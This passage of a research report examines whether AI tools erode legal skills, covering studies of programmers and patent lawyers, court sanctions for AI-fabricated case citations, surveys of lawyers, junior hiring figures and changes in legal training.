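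Among contestants at the collegiate finals who had started in the AI era, those whose practice had become more AI-like were on teams that scored slightly higher, by about 0.16 problems on an average of 4.8. Only 67 contestants in the analysis had started in that era, and each shared a score with two teammates.

Yao's explanation is that people can use AI to practice harder or to avoid practicing, and that AI-free qualifying rounds remove those who avoid practicing. The finalists would then be people whom AI had helped. That is plausible, but finalists also tend to have coaches and strong teammates, who could protect them from bad habits. The difference between the two groups of users also became much less certain when Yao accounted for people who had stopped practicing.

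A more basic doubt is whether the style indicates AI use at all. Practice did not change abruptly when ChatGPT appeared. Users who started before either of the main AI tools was released practiced in much the same way as later users did at the same stage of their careers. The newest and oldest users also did not differ in this way on the easiest problems, where AI was most likely to succeed right away. Yao accepts that AI alone does not explain the change in practice.

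If this interpretation is right, the slower improvement is a form of never-skilling rather than deskilling. The contests require people to write and correct programs under time pressure, which is closer to drafting than to reviewing. Still, the results suggest that some people can practice with AI and perform at the highest level without it. They are much weaker evidence about ordinary associates, who have not had to pass a series of AI-free tests against the best of their generation.

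### Patent lawyers after three months with AI

The field experiment closest to legal practice is *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), which registered a plan to recruit up to 350 lawyers from firms that draft patents for Google. About two-thirds would receive training and a specialized AI tool for their daily work, while the rest would work without the tool. Everyone would complete one set of test tasks at the start and a second set three months later. Experts would grade the work without knowing who had used AI.

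Yao summarizes the results, which Autor and colleagues published in September 2026. Lawyers wrote better drafts while using AI, and junior lawyers with AI matched senior ones. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used the tool did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did well or badly.

This is evidence against deskilling among the senior lawyers, at least over three months, and they seem to have learned something from working with AI. Autor and colleagues think AI helped some juniors learn faster but did the tasks that others would have learned from. They suggest that lawyers may need a foundation of expertise before they can gain lasting skill from AI-assisted practice. This agrees with Cline's worry about people who start out as reviewers, but it also means that some juniors did well.

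A firm that looked only at the juniors' average would miss a decline among some of them. Suppose ten associates would each have scored 60 without the tool. If five improve to 70 and five fall to 50, the average is still 60, and the firm might not be able to tell from their AI-assisted drafts which five are weaker.

Three months is short compared with a legal career, and even the juniors were already practicing lawyers. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about someone who has used AI since the first week of law school. Patent drafting is also unusually specialized, and a lawyer who does it every day may learn from an AI draft more easily than one who handles different kinds of dispute.

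In each round of the registered plan, after drafting part of a patent application, the lawyers were also to critique two finished drafts and mark corrections on them. No other field study comes as close to a partner's review of an associate's memo. But Yao's reported results cover AI-assisted drafting and overall performance on the later task, so they do not show whether the lawyers became better or worse at finding other people's mistakes.

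## Court records of AI errors that lawyers did not catch

None of the field studies has reported how many errors lawyers miss when they review AI drafts. Court decisions describe some of these errors, because a judge who penalizes a lawyer for a false citation usually explains what was wrong with the filing. The decisions are better evidence of how review fails than of how often it fails, because they cover only errors that someone caught.

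### What the hallucination database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has collected these decisions in a public database since April 2025. The database held 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. His coverage is best for the United States, where court information is more accessible.

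Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the database's page, explains that a decision qualifies if the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated content. An opponent's accusation is not enough. Some entries record only a warning, so the total is not a count of sanctions. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the file on October 12, 2026, and counted 1,492 American entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction.

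Daily Journal's *When AI gets lawyers in trouble, sanctions and State Bar discipline loom* gives an earlier tally of about 740 cases by kind of error. Many cases involved more than one kind, and more than half came from people without a lawyer.

| Kind of error | Cases | Approximate share | What a reviewer must do to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated content, typically an invented case | 611 | 82% | Look the case up |
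| Misrepresented holding | 336 | 45% | Read the case and understand it |
| False quotation | 222 | 30% | Compare the quotation with its source |

Vaquill counts 4 American entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by October 2026. Growth may now have stopped. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Some of this decline may disappear as he finds more decisions from those months. Earlier in the year, he estimated 350 to 400 cases a quarter in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, but his counts for the first two quarters are now well above that.

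Charlotin largely credits better AI tools for the decline. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites Liu and colleagues' finding that newer ChatGPT models did not consistently invent fewer citations. Both could be right if lawyers have moved from general chatbots to tools that search legal databases, or have started running citation checkers on their drafts. Charlotin also thinks there are not that many cases "all things considered". He has developed a citation checker, so he has no obvious commercial reason to play down the problem.

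### How the errors got past the lawyers

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) was the first of these cases to become famous. Two New York lawyers opposed an airline's motion to dismiss an injury claim with a filing that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had invented, and nobody checked the citations before the filing was submitted. According to Charlotin's entry, the lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and found that they had acted in bad faith, largely because of what they did after the citations were questioned.

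Later cases involved lawyers who had more safeguards. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Sanctions Order* in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026) concerns a contract dispute over legal fees in which both sides cited invented cases. The city's lead lawyer was a partner in a Texas firm whose policy required lawyers to independently verify the output of its AI research tool. Most of the training courses she attended in 2025 had covered AI. She still filed two memoranda that together cited four nonexistent cases. The court found that she knew the tool was not designed to cover Mississippi law. On the other side, a solo practitioner from Louisiana had an AI program draft a brief and did not check it. That brief cited two more nonexistent cases.

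Both lead lawyers came from out of state, so each worked with a Mississippi lawyer whose signature also appeared on the filings. One local lawyer had discussed the drafts with her colleague but had not checked the citations. The other had let his colleague sign earlier filings for him that he had not read, and she signed these for him in the same way. Two lawyers were responsible for each side's filings, but none of them reviewed the citations. The court discovered the invented cases itself when it could not find them.

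The judge fined the city's lead lawyer $3,500 and the plaintiff's lead lawyer $2,500, and barred both from appearing in that court in other cases for two years. The local lawyers had to pay $1,000 each and leave the case.

Large firms have had similar failures. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a lawyer at Morgan & Morgan, which has more than a thousand lawyers, uploaded draft motions to the firm's AI platform and asked it to add case law. Eight of the nine cases in the motions did not exist, according to Law360's *Injury Attys Sanctioned Over AI-Hallucinated Case Citations* (2025). Two other lawyers signed the motions, apparently without a chance to review them, according to Vaquill. The judge fined all three lawyers.

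Training and seniority did not prevent subtler errors in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a case in Delaware's Court of Chancery. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that a lawyer had AI revise a brief and did not verify the citations. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. In January the other side told the court that the brief contained invented quotations and false statements of law. The next day the lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself and did not sanction the firm.

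Removing the quotation marks took no legal knowledge, but correcting the descriptions would have required reading the cases and perhaps changing the argument. Lawyers took a similar shortcut in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon federal case. Vaquill reports that they deleted invented cases but left the statements of law those cases were supposed to support, and that the court called this a coverup.

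In another case, described in Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs*, a lawyer's law clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it. It contained more errors, and the judge fined him $1,000. A firm that checks the first draft carefully still has to check every later draft that AI has changed.

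Judges have missed such errors too. In Georgia, a trial judge issued an order in favor of a party who seems to have relied on invented cases, and an appeals court vacated the order in June 2025. Belanger (2025), in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, describes the order as apparently the first known ruling of its kind. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, reports that eight of the American entries for 2025 and the first seven months of 2026 involve judges. The other side's brief normally helps a trial judge find errors, but it won't reveal invented cases if the other side has not checked the citations either.

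### Effort, knowledge and experience

A paralegal could have caught the invented cases in *Mata*, *Withers* and *Wadsworth* by looking up the citations. The lawyers missed them because nobody checked, which is little evidence of whether they could have judged the legal argument. Most of the recorded cases also involve fabricated material, so the record suggests a lack of effort more than a lack of drafting skill.

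Many of the lawyers were also experienced, including the Texas partner and the head of the AI subcommittee. Years of drafting evidently do not guarantee that a lawyer will check. Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse* describes a California lawyer with 14 years in practice and no earlier discipline. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* that an Australian King's Counsel (a title for leading courtroom lawyers) apologized for citing nonexistent judgments in a murder case.

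Experience may even lead some lawyers to skip the check. The Texas partner told the court that her statements of law were correct even though the cases she cited were not. The judge did not count this in her favor, and quoted an Alabama court's concern about lawyers who are "already confident in their legal conclusion". A lawyer who already knows a rule may ask AI for a citation to support it and feel no need to read the case, while a beginner who is unsure of the rule has more reason to read it. No study has tested this, and a beginner may also trust the draft more.

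Lawyers often blame a lack of time. One in South Carolina told the court he had acted "out of haste and a naïve understanding of the technology", according to 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*. The California lawyer was caring for her ailing father. But lawyers who give these explanations are hoping for a lighter penalty, and would probably rather admit to rushing than to being unable to evaluate a case. In *Withers*, the plaintiff's lead lawyer said she had not known that AI could invent cases, and the judge did not believe her.

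Ignorance cannot explain errors that lawyers repeat after a warning. The lawyer who apologized at the *Withers* hearing filed papers citing nonexistent cases and statutes in a Louisiana bankruptcy court two months later. Scientific American describes an Alabama lawyer who promised a court that he would not cite nonexistent cases again, then cited more at the end of the next sentence. Teaching these lawyers to draft would do little good unless it also changed their habits.

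A lack of knowledge does seem to have contributed to some of these errors. One lawyer in 404 Media's article took on an appeal for free, realized he had no experience of appellate law, and hired a freelance paralegal to help draft the brief. He read the brief but not the cases it cited. The Texas partner had never handled another Mississippi case. Both could still have looked up the citations, but lawyers may rely most on AI or other people where they are least able to notice errors. If an experienced Mississippi lawyer had read the partner's brief, she might have wondered why she had never heard of a case it cited on suing a city.

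Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examines 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025 in which lawyers were caught submitting AI errors. Of the 129 law firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Pfefferkorn suggests that overworked lawyers with little support are especially drawn to AI, which fits the explanation based on time pressure. But small practices also make up much of the profession, and we would need to know how many AI-assisted filings they produce to tell whether their lawyers make this mistake more often. Larger firms may also have staff who check citations before filing.

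No published analysis appears to sort these lawyers by years in practice. Researchers could produce one fairly easily by looking up when each lawyer in the 587 American entries joined the bar. They would also need a comparison group, such as a random sample of lawyers who signed similar filings in the same courts. Without one, finding that 70% of the lawyers who got caught had more than ten years' experience would not show whether experienced lawyers are caught more often, because 70% of all signers might have that much experience too.

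Even this comparison would be flawed, because courts usually penalize the lawyers who sign a filing, and in a firm the signer is often senior to the person who prepared it. If an associate who has never drafted a brief reviews an AI draft badly and a partner signs it without reading it, the partner's name appears in the sanctions order, and the case looks like an experienced lawyer's error. Researchers would have to read each decision to find out who had reviewed the draft, and many decisions would not include that information.

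### Errors that seldom reach a sanctions order

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) calls it "somewhat chilling" that the record contains only the instances when someone got caught and the court reported it. Even lists of reported cases differ. In early June 2026, Charlotin's database had 1,058 American cases, while the research services Lexis and Westlaw had attached warnings about unverified citations to 889 and 797 decisions.

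Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, so these counts cannot be turned into an error rate. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares about 955 documented American cases with some 40 million lawsuits filed since January 2023, or roughly one in 41,000. But most of those lawsuits may have involved no AI, and many may have involved no legal argument. Even the share of text that detection software flagged in federal complaints does not show how many briefs lawyers draft with AI or how carefully they review them.

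Court records also overrepresent errors that are easy to prove. An opponent who finds an invented case can embarrass the other side by showing that it does not exist, and the court then has an obvious reason to ask about AI. If she finds that the other side overlooked an important decision, she will normally just cite it in her reply. The judge then rules against the weaker argument without asking whether AI drafted it.

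The following invented numbers show how strongly this could distort the record, even if all three kinds of error were equally common.

| | Invented case | Misstated holding | Missing decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings with the error | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Errors that an opponent or judge notices | 80 | 30 | 20 |
| Errors that a court then discusses as a possible AI failure | 40 | 6 | 1 |

Invented cases would make up 40 of the 47 recorded errors, or 85%, although they were only a third of the errors in the filings. If reviewers got worse and twice as many filings lacked an important decision, the record would grow by only one error. The database could therefore stay almost unchanged while the kind of review that depends most on legal knowledge got much worse.

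Court filings are the easiest legal documents to study because they are public and an opponent has a reason to attack them. A court might never see the memo in the supply contract example, or a contract with a missing clause. The client would follow the memo's advice, end the supply contract and perhaps lose a lawsuit over it, and nobody outside the firm would learn that AI had written the memo.

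As AI tools improve, the record may become an even poorer guide to the quality of review. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed in February 2026 that the errors are now often false quotations or statements of law. These are harder to notice than invented cases. If tools stop inventing cases altogether, the number of entries could fall sharply even if no lawyer became more careful.

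Researchers could learn more about omissions by listing the precedents on which a court based its ruling in an ordinary case and checking which of them each side's brief had failed to cite. If briefs with signs of AI drafting missed more of these precedents than similar briefs without them, lawyers would probably be failing to fill gaps in the drafts. The method would miss any precedent that both sides and the judge had overlooked. Researchers would also need a reliable way to identify AI drafting, and lawyers who use AI may differ in workload and ability from those who do not. But the method would measure a kind of error that requires legal knowledge to find, whether or not a court had sanctioned anyone for it.

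## Surveys, hiring figures and changes to training

Supervising lawyers see many drafts that never reach a court, so they may notice failures that don't appear in sanctions orders. In surveys and interviews, many of them say they worry about juniors who rely on AI. Firms still hire juniors in large numbers, though. Some firms and law schools are changing their training, mostly without measuring the results.

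### What lawyers say about juniors

LexisNexis' *The mentorship gap* reports a survey of 873 legal professionals in the UK and Ireland, carried out in December 2025 and January 2026. LexisNexis sells legal research services, including a tool called Lexis+ AI.

| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| Juniors have a gap in deep legal reasoning and argumentation | 72% |
| Juniors have a gap in verification and source-checking | 69% |
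| Juniors should treat AI as a "thinking partner", not a shortcut | 65% |
| Juniors should do exercises in checking AI output against authoritative sources | 52% |
| AI mainly strengthens learning | 2% |

LexisNexis did not publish its survey questions, and its descriptions of the 72% figure vary. In one place, it reports that 72% of lawyers are concerned that juniors who use AI will struggle to develop legal reasoning. In another, it reports that 72% see reasoning as a skills gap among juniors, which a lawyer could believe without blaming AI.

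The word "mainly" is important to the 2% figure. If respondents could also answer that AI both helps and harms learning, most who saw some benefit would presumably have chosen that. But LexisNexis leaves the word out of its headline figures, and so does Legal Cheek's *Research suggests AI is impacting junior lawyers' judgement*, so a reader of either could wrongly conclude that 98% of lawyers see no benefit.

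A vendor's survey also calls for caution because the vendor chooses the questions, the possible answers and which results to publish. LexisNexis describes juniors who cannot verify AI output, then recommends Lexis+ AI because it links its answers to trusted sources. The figures may still be accurate. If the 873 lawyers had been chosen at random, the 69% would be within about three points of the true share. But LexisNexis does not explain how it found its respondents, and lawyers who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer.

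Even a perfect sample would only measure opinion. The 69% is the share of respondents who see a gap, not the share of juniors who have one. If every partner supervised ten juniors and one of the ten was bad at checking sources, all the partners could truthfully report a gap, even though 90% of juniors checked sources well. The survey also has no earlier figure for comparison, so it cannot show whether partners thought better of juniors before AI. Partners now mostly see work that juniors did with AI, which is a poor guide to what juniors can do alone. To test these opinions, a firm could have partners rate individual associates, give the associates flawed memos to review, and see whether the ratings predicted who found the errors.

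Positive Group, a behavioral consultancy, worked with a Harvard Business School professor and two other organizations to interview 16 senior leaders of commercial law firms in six countries in September and October 2025, according to IDM's *Law Firms Risk 'Cognitive Surrender' to AI*. The firms included Baker McKenzie, White & Case and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anna Sutherland, an executive partner at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, said that juniors used to learn by repetition through drafting and other high-volume work, and that firms now have to make sure juniors still build solid skills. Another participant, quoted in Legal Cheek's *Junior lawyer development at risk as AI takes over volume work*, saw "less requirement to go and interrogate sources". The researchers worried more about firms pushing juniors into advanced work too early than about the loss of routine work itself.

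Sixteen interviews can show what leaders worry about, but not how common the problem is. IDM reports that dependence on AI "is impairing professional judgment", a much stronger claim than interviews can support, since nobody tested anyone's judgment. Positive Group's chief executive argues that firms need a psychological shift rather than a compliance policy, but Positive Group is a behavioral consultancy and would benefit if firms agreed. The researchers concede that no firm has yet shown how juniors can gain a deep understanding of law while working with AI.

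Senior lawyers disagree about how much drafting matters. Alessandro Galtieri, deputy general counsel at Colt Technology Services, told LexisNexis that letting AI draft would have little effect on juniors' development because drafting is "often just drudgery". He thinks they need the commercial and critical skills to instruct AI. Tony Randle of the law firm Shoosmiths expects AI to help juniors become proficient sooner, because it can explain its reasoning while it does the repetitive groundwork.

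Some juniors agree, including Feng (2026), who describes her first year as an associate in a Canadian office organized around technology in *I thought AI would take my legal job*. She often receives a small piece of a transaction, without its history, from a lawyer too busy to explain it. She asks an AI tool what a term means or why someone might have drafted a clause a certain way, checks the answer against authoritative materials, and then takes a more focused question to a senior colleague. She also feels less pressure to pretend she already understands.

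Feng uses AI much like the Middlebury students who treated it as a tutor. Her account shows that a junior can have this experience, but people who are unhappy with their training are less likely to write a column about it. Feeling more confident also does not mean finding more errors. Feng recalls that as a trainee she could not yet confidently assess an AI tool's legal analysis because it looked so sophisticated.

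Other young lawyers rarely use AI. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the NALP Foundation surveyed 1,302 people who had graduated from 26 American law schools in 2022. So (2026) reports in *A significant percentage of US law school grads rarely uses AI* that a significant percentage had access to AI but rarely used it. Most of the graduates had also started work before AI could draft well. They may be among the last lawyers whose first years resembled the old apprenticeship, so researchers who want to compare them with later graduates should test them soon.

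### Whether firms are hiring fewer juniors

Gray and Taylor (2026), in *Jobs & JDs Employment for the Class of 2025* from NALP, an American association of legal careers and recruitment professionals, report that American law firms hired about 940 fewer new graduates than the year before. Hiring at the largest firms fell for the first time since the class of 2014. The table lists these figures with others discussed below.

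| What the figure counts | Earlier | Latest | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New graduates in US law firms | 20,810 (class of 2024) | 19,869 (class of 2025) | −4.5% |
| New graduates in US firms with over 500 lawyers | About 7,130 (class of 2024) | 6,588 (class of 2025) | −7.5% |
| Average second-year summer associates per US law office | 10 (2023) | 8 (2025) | −20% |
| Training contracts at 109 firms in the UK | 2,593 (2026 list) | 2,549 (2027 list) | −1.7% |
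| New traineeships in Scotland | 764 (2023–24) | Nearly 800 (the following year) | About +4% |
| Graduate places at MinterEllison, Australia | 100 | 72 | −28% |

The American graduating class also shrank by 7%, so a graduate's chance of joining one of the largest firms stayed at about 18%. But the future supply of experienced reviewers depends more on the total number who join, which fell.

Gray, NALP's executive director, asks whether this is a temporary correction after several years of unusually heavy hiring or the start of a structural change driven partly by generative AI. For the class of 2025, the timing favors a correction. Large firms hire most new associates from the previous summer's interns, whom they choose about a year before the internship. They would therefore have recruited most of this class in 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. NALP called that recruiting cycle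 the softest since the Great Recession. Firms also hired 35% fewer experienced lawyers in 2023 than in 2022, which they would have had little reason to do if they were cutting back because AI could do juniors' work.

Later recruiting does not show a collapse either. NALP's *Law Student Recruiting Moves Earlier as Employer-Sponsored Hiring Expands, New Report Finds* (2026) reports that summer classes shrank again in 2025, which will probably mean fewer new associates in 2026. But firms made 0.4% more offers for summer 2026 than for summer 2025, although AI had improved a great deal in the meantime. Students accepted 52% of these offers, up from 49%. Together, these figures imply about 6% more students accepted a place. Munger Tolles & Olson, a Los Angeles firm, says its 2026 summer program was its largest ever, according to Law360's *Munger Tolles To Expand Summer Associate Revamp In 2027*.

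Firms may be relying more on lawyers trained elsewhere. NALP's *Lateral Hiring Across U.S. Law Firms Sees Robust Growth in 2025* (2026) reports strong growth in the hiring of experienced lawyers, and summer associate classes shrank that same year. Firms could be saving on training by recruiting from competitors, but they also hire more experienced lawyers when they have more work.

In the UK, most aspiring solicitors at large firms enter through training contracts, which usually last two years. Legal Cheek found that 25 of 109 firms had increased the number on offer, 24 had reduced it and 60 had kept it the same. The net loss was 44 places, nearly all of it from Linklaters, which cut its intake from 100 to 60. Some firms also take school leavers as solicitor apprentices. An earlier Legal Cheek article counted 194 apprentice places at 41 firms, which brought the number of entry-level jobs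 in corporate law to around a record high.

The Law Society of Scotland's *Trainee record broken again as strong growth continues* reports that the number of new traineeships has set a record for the third time in five years. The number entering training is also growing in Ireland, where 581 trainee solicitors started in 2025, according to the LSRA's *581 trainee solicitors and 139 student barristers commenced professional training in 2025* (2026).

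A few firms do blame AI for cuts in junior hiring. LawFuel's *MinterEllison Slashing Graduate Jobs* (2026) describes MinterEllison as the first major Australian firm to admit that AI is reducing its graduate hiring. Legal Cheek's *White-collar jobpocalypse* reports that the firm cut its graduate places from 100 to 72. Shafir's *Because of AI* (2026), published in the newspaper Globes on December 3, reports that half of Israel's large firms expect to cut trainee posts in the March 2027 hiring round because AI has changed what trainees do. The cuts would total several dozen posts. Firms' explanations are not conclusive, because a firm with too little work may prefer to blame AI.

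The less prestigious routes into the profession may be more at risk. The Global Recruiter's *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (2026) reports that paralegal vacancies have fallen by more than 60% since 2023, while the number of qualified solicitors has kept growing. Paralegal work can count toward qualifying as a solicitor in England and Wales, so people without a training contract often depend on it. But vacancies also fall when fewer paralegals leave their jobs, so paralegal employment has probably fallen less than vacancies have.

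So far, the entry route has narrowed at some large firms but has not closed, and most of the change is probably in what juniors do after they arrive. *The missing skill in legal AI training* (Runyon, 2026) cites Lucie Allen, co-chief executive of the legal training company Barbri, as saying that some partners and senior associates now quietly bypass juniors because AI gives them polished work faster. Hiring figures don't measure this kind of change, since a firm could hire as many associates as ever and give each of them half as much to write.

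Law firms already have data that could show whether junior lawyers are drafting less. Lawyers who bill by the hour record how they spend their time, and document systems usually record who created the first version of a file. If, for example, a firm's first-year associates spent 600 hours drafting in 2022 and 200 in 2026, the firm would know how much drafting practice they had lost. No firm appears to have published such figures.

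### How law schools are responding

Law schools have to decide when students should work without AI and when they should learn to use it. In a June 2026 memo to his faculty, Robert Chesney, dean of the University of Texas School of Law, tried to make room for both. Bloomberg Law reports that Chesney worries about "cognitive de-skilling" and considers AI much more tempting than older shortcuts such as commercial study aids, because it is private, always available and conversational.

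The memo recommends more Socratic teaching, in which a professor questions a student about a case in front of the class. Chesney thinks class is the only place where professors can be certain that students are learning without AI. The memo also recommends that professors urge students to do the hard work themselves first. Chesney describes it as a way to inform professors and share ideas, not a mandate. The school has almost eliminated take-home exams and uses software to restrict what students can do during in-class exams. Some professors who teach writing seminars, where cheating is hardest to prevent, ask students to document how they used AI. The school is also adding AI training to required courses and giving students licenses for legal AI tools.

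Other schools have chosen different rules:

| School | Rule on AI or devices |
|---|---|
| Berkeley | No AI to plan, outline, draft, revise, edit or translate work for credit |
| Columbia | No generative AI in exams or graded papers, even if the student documents it |
| Chicago | No AI in exams, but students may use it to brainstorm or proofread papers; no laptops, tablets or phones in core first-year classes |

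Chicago announced its device ban in July 2026 as a pilot, according to LawNext's *UChicago Law Bans Laptops from 1L Classrooms* (2026). TechSpot adds that students will discuss their research papers with professors, who can check that the students wrote and understood them. First-year students must also complete training modules on AI.

Legal Tech Monitor's *In Banning AI, Is Berkeley Law Shortchanging Its Students* (2026) accepts that first-year students must learn to read cases without AI, but objects to Berkeley's ban covering all three years. Students would not learn to check AI output until a summer job or their first months as associates, when a missed hallucination could harm a client instead of lowering a grade. The objection is strong if firms supervise new associates badly, but weaker if checking AI output is easy to learn for someone who already knows how to read a case.

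The Minnesota trial, whose participants had already learned to read cases, offers some support for allowing AI after the first year. Nobody has tested first-year students, so the case for making them work without AI relies mainly on teachers' judgment and on experiments outside law in which ready-made answers reduced learning.

Daniel Linna of Northwestern's law school told Bloomberg Law that a professor using the Socratic method may call on a student only one to three times during a course. He would rather build AI tutors that let students practice as often as they like. The high school mathematics trial partly supports him. The tutor that gave hints avoided the harm that ready-made answers caused, but students who used it did no better on the later exam than students without a tutor.

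None of these schools appears to have published results. Chicago's pilot covers all core first-year classes, so the school can compare its students only with those from earlier years, who may differ in other ways. If it had banned devices in a random half of those classes, it could have given everyone the same exam and measured the ban's effect.

### What firms could ask juniors to do

Some proposed training starts before the junior sees an AI draft. PLI, a nonprofit that trains lawyers, recommends this in *The AI-Ready Lawyer*, its framework of the skills lawyers need to work with AI. At the middle level of proficiency, a lawyer routinely forms her own view before consulting AI and then works out why the two differ. At the lowest level, she only needs to understand that an AI analysis may bias her own. This order seems backwards for training, because a beginner has fewer views of her own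 and is easier to mislead.

Medical trials have had mixed results on whether committing to an answer first improves decisions, and they did not test whether it improves learning. In the logic puzzle experiment, people who thought for longer before asking for help improved more, but they may have been more capable to begin with. No published study has tested the method on associates. A firm that tries it should keep the associate's notes so that a partner can see which issues she missed, which ones the AI missed, and whether her lists improve over the year.

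Allen suggests that junior lawyers check AI drafts with a checklist like the ones pilots use. The junior confirms that each statement has a traceable source, opens the source, and makes sure she could explain and defend what it says. She then writes a short "judgment memo" explaining where she used AI, what she questioned and how she found any errors. Allen would have students start this in law school and repeat it until it becomes a habit.

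A checklist would probably have prevented many of the invented citations in the court records, because those lawyers did not look the cases up. In the Los Angeles default-judgment study, law students with a checklist found most of the defects, but no students worked without one, so the study does not show how much it helped. Allen's steps all start from something the AI wrote, so they would not lead a junior to the missing waiver decision in the supply contract memo unless someone added a question about what the draft left out. A busy associate could also have AI write her judgment memo.

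Just over half of the LexisNexis respondents supported exercises in checking AI output. An ordinary checking exercise has no answer key unless someone already knows where the errors are. Planting errors in the draft would test whether a lawyer who has never drafted can check AI output, especially if someone also removed a case or clause that should be there.

A single exercise is a poor measure of one person's skill. An associate who catches 60% of errors in the long run would catch four or fewer of ten errors, or eight or more, about one time in three. With fifty errors, she would nearly always catch between 23 and 37. A firm could reach fifty by planting five in each of ten drafts over a year. The experiments on automation support this practice indirectly, since people seldom notice their own lapses without feedback. But no firm appears to have published its associates' scores, or shown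 that they rise with practice or carry over to real drafts.

Simulated matters could test more of the job. An associate might interview a client, receive an AI memo, advise the client, and later find out that the memo omitted a court decision that defeats the client's case. She would see the consequences of a poor review without harming anyone. Allen considers simulation the clearest way forward, but she has a commercial interest in this view because Barbri plans to sell a simulation tool. The best evidence comes from outside law, where people who practiced empathic communication with AI feedback improved a good deal. But people can practice that skill in one conversation, so it may be much easier to simulate than knowledge of which cases matter in a field.

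Partners can also ask juniors to explain their reasoning aloud. Solicitors Journal's *The illusion of competence in the age of AI* describes a junior's note on a limitation defense, the argument that a claimant has sued too late. The note was well organized and confidently written, but it relied on cases whose facts differed in important ways. The junior had produced it by repeatedly prompting an AI tool to refine its first draft. The article argues that reading the cases would probably have revealed the problem, and that firms should question juniors about their reasoning as well as judge the draft.

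Questioning juniors should at least reveal who does not understand the work, as questions did in Balepur and colleagues' programming trial. It is less clear whether questioning also teaches juniors to review. Chi and Wylie's theory predicts that people learn most when they defend an argument to someone who argues back, but nobody has compared associates who face such questions with those who do not.

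It would also take partners' time. If a partner who bills $600 an hour spends 15 minutes questioning an associate about each of 100 memos a year, the firm gives up as much as $15,000 in fees. Losing a client would cost much more, but firms that already train too little because rivals may hire their associates will be reluctant to give up those fees.

A large firm could find out whether one of these methods works by introducing it in half of its offices, chosen at random, and in the others a year later. Associates in all the offices would review the same memos, which contain planted errors, at the start and after twelve months. This would cost little more than the training itself. PLI describes measuring AI competency as an emerging challenge and argues that traditional written tests cannot capture it. A firm can still count how many planted errors an associate finds, though such tests may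 not capture judgment as a whole.

### Time served and practice without AI

Regulators mostly check how long juniors train, though they could also require firms to train them well. To qualify as a solicitor in England and Wales, a candidate generally needs two years of work experience. A solicitor or the employer's compliance officer confirms how long the candidate worked and that the work gave her a chance to develop some of the skills the Solicitors Regulation Authority requires. Neither has to confirm that she developed them. Two years of approving AI memos could therefore count as much toward qualification as two years of drafting under a careful supervisor.

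Would-be solicitors who take the standard route must also pass national exams that include timed legal research and drafting tasks, which gives them a reason to learn to draft without AI. But a short exercise on an invented matter cannot show whether someone would notice a missing decision in a long brief, and solicitors do not retake the exams later in their careers. Most American states similarly require qualified lawyers to attend a certain number of hours of continuing education but do not test whether they have learned anything.

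Some people would have lawyers practice without AI from time to time, as airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand. Juniors could do the Slaw columnist's slow assignments, and partners might research and draft one brief a year alone. Ebbatson and colleagues' study of pilots is the best argument for including partners. But it was about manual flying, and the senior patent lawyers in Autor and colleagues' trial showed no loss of skill after three months with AI.

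Nobody has measured what such practice does for lawyers or how much of it they would need. One brief a year might preserve a partner's skill, or it might be too little. The practice would be expensive if clients refused to pay for hours that AI could have saved, so firms might have to use past matters for which they already know the answer. A partner could then compare her brief with the decisions the court relied on and see which ones she had missed.
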